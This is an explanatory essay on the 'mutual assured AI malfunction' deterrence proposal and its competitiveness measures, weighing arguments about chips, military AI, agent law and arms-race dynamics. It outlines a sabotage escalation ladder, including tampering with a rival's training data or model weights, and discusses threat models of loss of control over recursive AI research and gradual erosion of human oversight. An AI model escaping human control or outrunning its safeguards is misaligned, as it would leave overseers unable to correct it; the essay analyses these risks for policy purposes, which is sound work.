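# National competitiveness measures alongside mutual assured AI malfunction: chips, military AI and the law of AI agents

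## The deterrence proposal and the measures that accompany it

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed standoff among great powers in which each holds back from building superintelligence because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Alongside deterrence, the paper advises states to grow stronger through AI by making advanced chips at home, adopting AI in their armed forces, recruiting foreign scientists and writing laws for AI systems that act on people's behalf.

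Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, instead defines it as a system that exceeds human capabilities across all strategically important domains. In autumn 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, report that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend a role for the federal government.

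A state might fear a rival's superintelligence because of the military advantage it could bring. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It would then hold a strategic monopoly, meaning it could dictate terms to all other states, including nuclear powers. Promises would do little to reassure other states; in the paper's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. A state that lost control of its superintelligence would also endanger everyone, including its allies.

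This argument requires that one state be able to pull far ahead, and critics doubt it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short lead could become unbridgeable through intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors at machine speed with minimal human oversight. Present practice, in which AI assists human researchers, does not count. TheKEY question of speed matters because a threat of sabotage deters little if the project can finish before rivals act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take days to weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run to months or years.

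### How the threat would work

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an unwanted action. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says the deterring side communicates a red line and credibly commits to penalise whoever crosses it. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals threaten to preemptively disrupt an AI project once they see it as an imminent danger to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and add that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the threat alone could deter a destabilising project.

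The paper calls sabotage of a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and it arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder that starts with espionage to learn how far the rival has got. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. If that fails, a state can turn to overt cyberattacks on the datacentres that house the chips, or on the cooling and power plants that keep them running. The last two steps are physical strikes on datacentres and hostilities that extend beyond AI. Escalating in steps lets a state show growing alarm and gives its rival a chance to stop before any physical strike.

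Some in Washington now discuss the upper rungs openly. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report whose author wants the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese datacentres to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks). The report, *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as such AI arrives.

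Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is well within the reach of a major power. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

It is less clear whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, observe that a state loses about as much by halting its project under threat as by carrying on and being attacked, since it loses the programme either way, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacentres, leaving less for research, and that threats aimed at recursion in particular would push it towards less risky methods. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only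 the claim that MAIM would slow and steer a determined state. Their further belief that such a state would give up altogether rests on their judgement of how governments behave.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that a red line as vague as "AGI" would not work, and it names intelligence recursion as the clearest case for disruption. It accepts some ambiguity about everything short of that, which continuing talks between states would narrow. It notes that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and no rival seems willing to test it. Under this ambiguity, a state cannot be sure which of its ordinary AI investments a rival will tolerate.

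To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states explain their escalation ladders to one another, place datacentres far from cities and let rivals verify what goes on inside them. They also advise states against hardening their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a dash. Hendrycks and Khoja present all this as a way to gain a few years until states can move to a deterrence regime based on verification.

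### Three pillars

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence aims to influence the intent of superpowers. Nonproliferation limits the capabilities of terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats do not reliably restrain. Competitiveness concerns a state's own strength.

The nonproliferation pillar borrows from the control of fissile material. It mainly covers compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, which consists mostly of specialised AI chips in datacentres. States would record who owns high-end chips, check where they are and punish smuggling. Companies would guard their model weights and build in safeguards against malicious users. The authors want enough security to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, but consider security against a superpower's spies far less crucial. This fits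 MAIM, which depends on superpowers being able to spy on and sabotage one another's projects.

Competitiveness starts from a different premise, that successful adoption of AI will help determine national strength, so states will want it whatever happens with superintelligence. The paper's summary refers to states in general, but the centre's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* that domestic chipmaking and agent law are meant to keep the United States a leader in AI.

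Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American "AI Manhattan Project", a national programme to build superintelligence, because rivals would easily find its datacentres and sabotage it. The competitiveness measures are therefore compatible with the strategy's other pillars only if they stop short of such a project and are seen to do so.

### The competitiveness measures

For the military, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states secure their drone supply chains. Cheap uncrewed aircraft have become central to the war in Ukraine, and Chinese firms dominate the market for small drones and many of their parts. A state in conflict with China, or just out of favour with it, could run short of drones and parts.

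They also want AI in command and control, the system through which commanders receive information, make decisions and issue orders. Software can sift sensor reports faster than a human staff, and the side that decides sooner often has the advantage. They specify that this should be done "carefully". A false alarm that tired officers approve without checking could start a fight that neither government chose. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, AI came close to starting such a fight during a flare-up between the United States and China.

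AI in cyber offence means using AI systems to find and exploit weaknesses in an adversary's networks. It is the measure closest to MAIM, because cyberattacks are the middle steps of the escalation ladder. A state that gets better at them can threaten a rival's AI project more credibly, but it can also do more damage to the rival's hospitals, banks and missile warning systems. The rival cannot tell from outside which use the state intends.

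Domestic chip manufacturing is probably the most expensive measure. Most of the factories (fabs) that can make the best AI chips are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states build fabs at home so that a blockade or a war would not cut off their supply.

The legal measure deals with AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a person or organisation, for example by spending money, running software or making contracts. Legislatures and courts wrote most of the relevant law with human actors in mind. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes basic constraints on agents that follow the spirit of that law, such as a duty to take reasonable care. These constraints would add to national strength by building trust, because firms will hand more work to agents if they know what the agents may do and who is responsible for any damage they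 cause.

The immigration proposal would make it easier for AI scientists to get visas and stay in the United States. It covers only one small profession and is cheap compared with building a chip factory. Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese researchers were heavily represented at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS, reaching as much as half in 2022. Many of the people an American laboratory would most like to hire are therefore Chinese. When one of them moves from a laboratory in Beijing to one in California, the United States gains a researcher whom China loses, which shifts relative power more directly than most measures do.

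Immigration also affects how well states can watch each other. In arguing against an AI Manhattan Project, *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that many researchers at American laboratories have backgrounds and family in rival nations, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. A secret national programme would have to do without many of the best researchers. A state that recruits heavily abroad therefore has a reason to keep its laboratories fairly open. This openness is a nuisance for a company with trade secrets, but under MAIM it is closer to an advantage, because rivals who can see what a laboratory is doing have less cause to assume the worst.

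The proposal on political stability aims to improve government decisions and protect against the disruptive effects of rapid automation. If AI systems take over work quickly, people may lose their incomes before new jobs appear, and a government facing mass unemployment has less attention and money for anything else. AI could also improve decisions, for instance by forecasting the likely results of a policy before ministers adopt it. Such forecasts would be most useful in a crisis, when leaders have to judge within days whether a rival's new datacentre threatens them.

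Political stability is an odd fit for a programme of competition, because the United States can manage automation well without making China less safe, and each government has an interest in the other making sober decisions. The other measures in the competitiveness pillar make stability harder to maintain. They encourage rapid adoption of AI, so a state that succeeds with them will have more disruption to cushion.

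Under the heading "Improve relative power over other states", the paper lists measures of success that include the share of high-end AI chips made domestically and the share of GDP, a country's yearly economic output, that comes from AI. The heading describes a contest in which one state's gain is another's loss. Of these two measures, only the chip share necessarily works that way, since one country's share of the world's AI chips can grow only if another's shrinks. The United States and China could both raise the share of their GDP that comes from AI in the same year.

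These measures may be too narrow even for judging competition. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises American policy debates for judging the AI contest by semiconductors, frontier models and cloud infrastructure, which favours areas where the United States is strong. Its own assessment ranges from raw materials, components and energy to communication networks and the devices people use, where China could gain a great deal of ground. A state might therefore score well on domestic chips and still fall behind. Neither set of measures covers how close a state has come to intelligence recursion or how exposed its datacentres are to sabotage, which a rival would most want to know under MAIM.

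Commentators disagree about whether a state can increase its relative power and still convince its rivals that it will not try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold that national strength and deterrence support each other. Critics who reason from the security dilemma, in which one state's steps towards safety make another less safe, hold that the competitiveness measures feed the race. America's AI Action Plan makes victory the aim, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the plan's cover carries the tagline "Winning the Race". Advocates of resilience would give up threats of sabotage and prepare societies to withstand the effects advanced AI may have.

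## The case that national strength and deterrence support each other

The case begins with the claim that great powers will compete over AI whatever anyone advises. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reason that no higher authority protects states, so each builds up its own strength and watches how it compares with its rivals. A state can do this out of caution, without wanting to dominate. Companies face similar pressure. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks argues that competition largely decides in advance what AI companies do, and that they will not stop voluntarily.

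The authors want to direct the rivalry between the United States and China because nobody can end it. Deterrence rules out a bid for a strategic monopoly but leaves other forms of competition open. Hendrycks names robotics, AI chips and drones as fields in which the two countries could go on competing. The authors compare this approach to the Cold War policy of containment.

Capable AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country with more chips can put more agents to work. Industrial capacity also determines how quickly a country can use an invention. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second. Similarly, a superintelligence might design a missile defence, but the country would still need factories to build it.

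A lead in factories is also easier to keep than a lead in models, which a rival can copy by stealing a file. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack, the messaging software, could expose the internal discussions of the leading American laboratories. Keeping a superpower's spies out would take years. The authors therefore advise superpowers to stop trying to be the only one with capable AI and to compete in chips and drones.

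National strength would help deterrence by keeping the great powers roughly level. In March 2025 Hendrycks judged that the United States and China had similar models and data, that China could build power plants faster, and that chips were the main American advantage. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if a war over Taiwan cut off the American chip supply, China could gain a decisive lead and perhaps become the only great power. Chip factories in the United States would protect the balance that mutual deterrence depends on. Deterrence would also help national strength, because a government that trusts the threat of sabotage to hold its rivals back can make investments that take ten years to pay off and need not put everything into a rush to build superintelligence.

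### A response for each threat

Hendrycks and colleagues list six threats and assign each to one of their three pillars.

| Threat | What could happen | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting basis of power | National strength comes to depend on AI chips | Competitiveness, through domestic chipmaking |
| Destabilising superweapons | AI helps one state develop weapons its rivals cannot counter | Deterrence, through MAIM |
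| Terrorism | AI helps small groups make bioweapons or attack power and water systems | Nonproliferation |
| Unleashed AI agents | Someone releases a capable system without safeguards | Nonproliferation |
| Erosion of control | People hand decisions to AI little by little and cannot take them back | Competitiveness, through forecasts and fiduciary duties |
| Loss of recursion control | Automated AI research outruns its safeguards | Deterrence, through MAIM |

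MAIM covers superweapons and loss of control over recursive AI development because a single project could leave other states with no chance to recover. Economic power shifts more gradually. A state whose rival grows richer through AI has time to grow too, but it needs a secure supply of chips to do so.

It is less obvious how competitiveness measures would help against erosion of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that managers and officers who refuse to rely on AI will fall behind those who accept it. Over time, people lose the skills to do the work themselves, and switching the systems off becomes too disruptive. Fiduciary duties, like those a lawyer owes a client, would require an AI agent to stay loyal to the person it serves and keep that person reasonably informed. AI forecasts would show the same person where a decision is likely to lead. Both could help people keep real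 authority over their machines. However, competition pushes people to give up that authority, and the competitiveness pillar encourages competition. A state that adopts AI quickly will therefore need these duties more than one that adopts it slowly.

### Between a pause and a crash project

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three alternatives. One is a hands-off strategy, which would let companies sell chips to anyone, including adversaries, and publish the weights of advanced models. The paper calls it neither credible nor coherent as a security policy.

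They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, such as hacking, and because, without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary states would accept a halt only if someone could detect violations and stop them. These are objections to an unenforced pause, since MAIM is itself meant to hold back recursion, by force if necessary.

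*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives more reason to think that states might choose restraint. In its model, each state weighs the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence could do against the fear that its rival will build superintelligence first. If both states give catastrophe too little weight, they race. In another version of the game, both prefer a mutual pause, but they need to coordinate because neither wants to pause alone. A credible threat of sabotage could help by making it harder for either state to gain by breaking the pause. Whether leaders want a pause would still depend on how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be.

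At the other extreme, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a version in which the government uses emergency production powers to send chips to a desert compound, where top researchers try to build superintelligence. Such a project would risk sabotage, and it could do damage even if it failed. In one of the paper's scenarios, the United States keeps control of a recursion but gets no superweapon from it, and Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks also thinks the plan has become less realistic as the American lead has shrunk.

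Hendrycks and colleagues call their approach "medium control". Their table places it between low control, in which states accelerate AI without restrictions, and high control, in which they pause it. Medium control includes competitiveness alongside deterrence and nonproliferation. It differs from a pause mainly because states keep competing by building and using AI. Several responsible states would hold the most dangerous models, rather than everyone, as under low control, or a single state, as under high control. At home, governments would require tests and clarify who is liable for harm, but would not nationalise the industry.

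### Three test cases

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives no formal test for which national projects are acceptable, but it implies that a state may build what makes it stronger, provided that the project is not a bid for a strategic monopoly.

A new fab passes this test because it protects the country against a cut in supply and adds to the chips its economy can use. But a state could later run a forbidden project on those chips, so permission to build the fab does not cover every use of them. Inspectors would have to check the datacentres where the chips end up.

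A drone factory also passes if it makes ordinary military drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes large-scale production as nearly unavoidable for any state that wants to defend itself. It recommends crisis hotlines and regular exchanges between rivals, because an autonomous drone could misread a signal or approach a disputed border. The rule is less clear for more advanced designs. The paper lists "next-generation drones" among the superweapons that could give a state sweeping advantages while leaving its rivals' nuclear deterrent intact, and its table assigns superweapons to MAIM. A rival could therefore accept the factory but object to its engineers' work on more advanced drones.

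A fully automated AI research programme fails the test. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which a developer builds an AI researcher that works at about 100 times human pace, then copies it 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up research only tenfold, they would make a decade of progress in a year. The programme fails the test whether an army or a company runs it, because a company that only wanted a better commercial product could still lose control of the result or give its government a decisive advantage.

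### Spreading AI through the economy

Several analysts make a separate argument for ordinary competition. They think a country gains most from spreading AI widely through its economy, which economists call diffusion, and much less from reaching some threshold of capability first. Many people in national security circles imagine a sprint that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will win within a few years. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) instead predicts a marathon of diffusion and proposes a national strategy for it.

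Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain industrialised faster than the Netherlands and France because machine-making and mechanisation spread gradually through its whole economy. The cotton industry grew faster and gets more attention, but in Ding's view it mattered less. If AI follows the same course, a country could lead in frontier models and still lose ground to one whose factories and hospitals make better use of slightly older models.

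This helps the case for channelling rivalry, because a state that stopped racing to superintelligence would then give up little. Eric Schmidt, one of the authors, has made a similar point. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses op-eds in which he and Jack Shanahan criticise the American focus on AGI and praise China for applying AI throughout society. CSET's research supports the criticism, but it also warns that China has not lost interest in more advanced AI.

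China's policies favour adoption. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), the government promotes AI in science, manufacturing, education and health care through its "AI Plus" initiative. One target industry in the latest five-year plan is "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Chinese robotaxi services are expanding abroad, and several firms are racing to produce thousands of humanoid robots. Users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, have downloaded more Chinese models than American ones.

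One explanation for this strategy, from research summarised by Harvard's D3 Institute, is that American services favour AI for office work and Chinese industry favours AI for factories and logistics. Brookings also points to necessity, since American export controls have limited China's access to the best chips and Beijing has restricted some imports to protect its own chipmakers. China might therefore put more effort into frontier AI if it had plenty of chips.

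Analysts disagree about whether the United States or China is ahead. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may be years ahead in deployment, from ports and power grids to hospitals. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Robotaxis and download counts are good evidence that people use Chinese AI, but they don't show how much it adds to China's output. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, covers both the frontier and diffusion. It counts at least five races, including one to innovate and others to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

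The diffusion argument is much weaker if superintelligence is possible. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese "fast follow" plan to accept models one or two years behind America's while putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting. The plan makes sense only for a government that doubts AI will rapidly improve itself. If American systems became superintelligent during those two years, China's advantage in robots would count for much less.

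A second RAND report examines whether an early lead in AGI would last. Rivals might invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as with earlier technologies, or AGI might let the leader stay ahead permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a permanent lead, so they cannot rely on rivals catching up to make a dash for AGI pointless, and they need deterrence to block it. If deterrence works, countries are left with long-term competition.

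China's preference for adoption also creates a problem for MAIM. An article in War on the Rocks finds little public evidence that Beijing sees an AGI breakthrough as a medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures. If Beijing does not fear a breakthrough, it has little reason to threaten sabotage to prevent one, and the United States would face no deterrent from its main rival until that view changed.

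### How the standoff would end

*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that states will grow rich by adopting AI while deterrence holds, and that leaders with more to lose will value trade and good relations more. In a period of détente, states could then agree how to share the benefits of superintelligence and develop it together, through a slow process of AI improving AI under joint supervision. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this would come much later.

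Deterrence is meant to lead states to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to do so without a strong reason, and that the risk of sabotage gives them one. A state whose datacentres are open to inspection can show that it is not attempting a recursion. The original paper suggests that AI systems might do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, so that no foreign official sees its secrets. States could also build jointly controlled off-switches.

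The recursion would have to be slow enough for people to check it thoroughly, but a state in a race could not accept being held to human speed. The paper uses the first atomic test as an example of the caution needed. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The paper warns that competing governments might accept a greater than 10 per cent chance of losing control.

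The step from growth to détente is the weakest part of this plan. The paper says only that détente "could take root", and growth also gives governments more money to spend on rivalry. Domestic chipmaking may even work against détente, because the plan relies on leaders valuing economic interdependence, and one purpose of a domestic fab is to depend less on other countries. The two aims are compatible if countries make critical goods at home and trade the rest freely, but they would have to agree on which goods are critical.

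Events in 2026 offer some support for the idea that rivals can compete and negotiate at once. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026).

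Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI and discussed about $60 billion in tariff cuts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The two leaders discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, which they would need before they could supervise its development together.

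### What has to be true

The case depends on rivals recognising a bid for monopoly. That may be difficult, because the same chips can serve customers or run a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

The case also requires that national strength short of such a bid not frighten rivals into sabotage. The authors cast some doubt on this when they write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", because a state could fall that far behind through ordinary competition, without anyone attempting a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The case is therefore more convincing for the United States and China while they remain close than for countries that fall behind both.

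Leaders must accept that the limit applies to their own country as well as to its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. Since Hendrycks does not expect companies to hold back on their own, Washington would have to restrain some of its most successful firms or leave the task to foreign saboteurs. Some in the industry may now be more willing to accept a limit. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for companies to slow the improvement of AI models and to coordinate as far as possible with authoritarian governments. Ferguson considers the idea irrational, and a government that sees AI as a race it must win could well agree.

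## The case that the measures feed the race

A state can build chip factories and drones purely to protect itself and still frighten its rivals into building more. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Critics think the competitiveness measures have this effect, and that the resulting build-up would bring a bid for superintelligence closer.

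Jervis contrasts states with private citizens, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. German leaders knew that in any quarrel their colonies and merchant ships would be at Britain's mercy, whatever the British intended.

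Governments can also talk themselves into a build-up. In 1903 a British army memorandum favoured building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one, while if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. As Jervis points out, the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

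### When the dilemma is strongest

According to Jervis, the strength of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. He asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it, and whether striking first with the forces both sides already have gives an advantage. If defence is cheaper, a state can restore its security by spending less than its rival did. The rival then responds with a still smaller increase, and the build-up levels off.

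The other variable is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Forts with fixed guns, for example, cannot be used to invade another country. When states can protect themselves with forces like these, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they get some warning when a state starts buying weapons for an attack. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
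|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and both sides are tempted to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can all be fairly secure |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to the top right. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, because its leaders believed attack had a large advantage. They were wrong, since trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argues Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood their weapons. Leaders' beliefs about a technology can therefore matter as much as the technology.

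### Chips, drones and agent law in the grid

AI chips belong in the top row, because the same chip can serve a hospital or run a recursion. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a broader version of this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. If it worked, it would move AI into the bottom row.

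The right column for chips depends on how suddenly AI progress could put one state ahead. If a few months of intelligence recursion could give a state an unbeatable lead, the first mover would have a great advantage and chips would belong in the doubly dangerous world. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields. If so, a state that fell behind would have time to respond, and the dilemma would be milder.

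Domestic fabs could also calm a rivalry, because a country that makes its own chips has less reason to fight over another country's factories. Jervis observes that countries without vital supplies of their own often try to control them abroad, which partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

Jervis notes that under nuclear deterrence, a state that could shield its cities from retaliation would be free to attack, so its rivals treat the shield as a threat. Under MAIM, rivals could see a domestic chip fab in a similar way. A fab makes it harder to stop a country's AI project by cutting off its chip supply, so a rival could see it as protection for a future bid for superintelligence, although saboteurs could also target the fab itself.

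Ordinary drones are easier to place. Jervis treats limited range as an imperfect sign of defensive purpose: Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could not reach far into Israel, yet they covered Egypt's attack in 1973. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, guesses that advanced AI would favour defence in conventional war, because better sensors and targeting help both sides but attackers have to cross open ground. On that view, ordinary drones belong in the top right, where peaceful states can arm without gravely endangering each other. The next-generation drones and cyberweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues list as possible superweapons would be more alarming.

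Agent law fits the doubly stable world because a duty of reasonable care gives a state no new means of attack, and a foreign government can read the statute for itself. If the law helped the country's economy, rivals could copy it.

### Richardson's arms race model

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with two equations, which show how a build-up can either settle down or run away:

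x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the AI strength of two states, in arbitrary units, and x′ and y′ are the rates at which that strength changes. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's strength. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly cost and political resistance hold each state back as its own build-up grows. For AI, the costs would include chips and electricity. The constants g and h cover reasons to build that do not depend on the rival's current strength, such as commercial demand, ambition or an old grievance.

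The build-up settles at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. To use invented numbers, suppose a and b are 0.5, k and l are 0.3, and g and h are 10. Both states stop building when their rates of change reach zero. Since the two states are identical, this happens when 0.3x − 0.5x + 10 = 0, so each settles at 50.

| Values | First state settles at | Second state settles at |
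|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50 | 50 |
| g rises to 15 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| k and l rise to 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| k and l rise to 0.6 | No stable level | No stable level |

A national competitiveness programme would raise g. In the second row, the first state adds 15.6 units of strength, but its rival, whose own motives have not changed, adds 9.4 in response. The first state ends up only about 6 units ahead, so the build-up is wasteful, though it is stable.

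The programme is much more dangerous if it also makes the two states more sensitive to each other. Raising k and l from 0.3 to 0.4 doubles the level at which they settle. At 0.6, kl is 0.36 and ab only 0.25, so each increase provokes further increases without end. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves argue for the kind of response that k measures. They report that China spends the equivalent of a US CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories, on its own chipmaking every year, and argue from this that other countries should build fabs too.

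Supporters of MAIM could answer that deterrence lowers k and l, because a state confident that it could stop a rival's bid for superintelligence has less reason to match every datacentre the rival builds. The model cannot show whether this effect would be larger than the fear that the build-up creates.

The model also counts a chip used in a hospital the same as one used in an intelligence recursion. Its states respond mechanically to current strength, without planning ahead, negotiating or sabotaging each other, and it doesn't allow for a sudden breakthrough that would make the totals irrelevant. Jervis finds that Richardson's theory works well for the years before 1914, when defence budgets reacted sharply to increases on the other side. It would be a good guide to AI only if governments came to see a rival's lead as equally urgent.

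### The tension over relative power

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Hendrycks and colleagues themselves. Their claim that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage" in AI is hard to reconcile with measures that aim to improve a state's relative power. They want the Western world to stay "at the forefront" of AI, the United States to "maintain its edge" and the West to keep its "decisive AI chip advantage".

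A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the paper calls for America to keep China at a disadvantage that, by the paper's own account, China will not accept. The paper also warns that leaders who fear falling behind could tolerate a high risk of losing control of their AI. If that is right, a wider American lead would make China more reckless.

This objection can be partly answered. The claim about a large disadvantage concerns a rival with vastly more powerful AI, which would threaten other states' survival. A lead in chip production, or a few months' lead in models, does not by itself pose that threat. But *Superintelligence Strategy* never says how large a disadvantage is too large, and it expects AI chips to become a main source of national power. The measures could therefore be compatible with deterrence at first but become incompatible with it if they worked very well.

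Readers can easily miss the distinction *Superintelligence Strategy* draws between strength and racing. Mazarr, a RAND expert who has studied the proposal closely and co-written a critique of it, summarises its competitiveness pillar as "ensuring that others don't get to superintelligence first". The paper does not say this. Its conclusion calls for a shift away from winning the race to superintelligence and towards deterrence, and its competitiveness chapter is about chips, drones, law and political stability. If Mazarr reads the pillar this way, a Chinese analyst who already distrusts Washington may do so too, though one parenthesis by a critic is slight evidence of what Beijing thinks.

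### Arguments against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They define a state as racing when its main aim in frontier AI is to speed up its own development and reach AGI before others. They start from the case for racing, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma in that each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They then change the payoffs in three steps.

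| Outcome for one state | Case for racing | After adding the risks of racing | After doubting that the winner would dominate | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff from both sides racing falls because speed makes catastrophe more likely. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it, and laws and institutions have less time to adapt. The payoff from racing alone falls because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its datacentres, which might keep it from getting far enough ahead to dominate. The payoff from mutual restraint rises because states could cooperate by sharing safety research and verifying each other's compliance.

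The result is a stag hunt, which Jervis also uses to explain why states that want the same thing fail to cooperate. Hunters who trust each other catch a stag and eat well, but any of them may settle for a rabbit if they suspect that someone else will. In the final column, a state still does better by racing if its rival races, because it gets 1 instead of 0, so its best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Taken literally, the numbers make restraint the better choice only when a state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back, though the exact threshold means little because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

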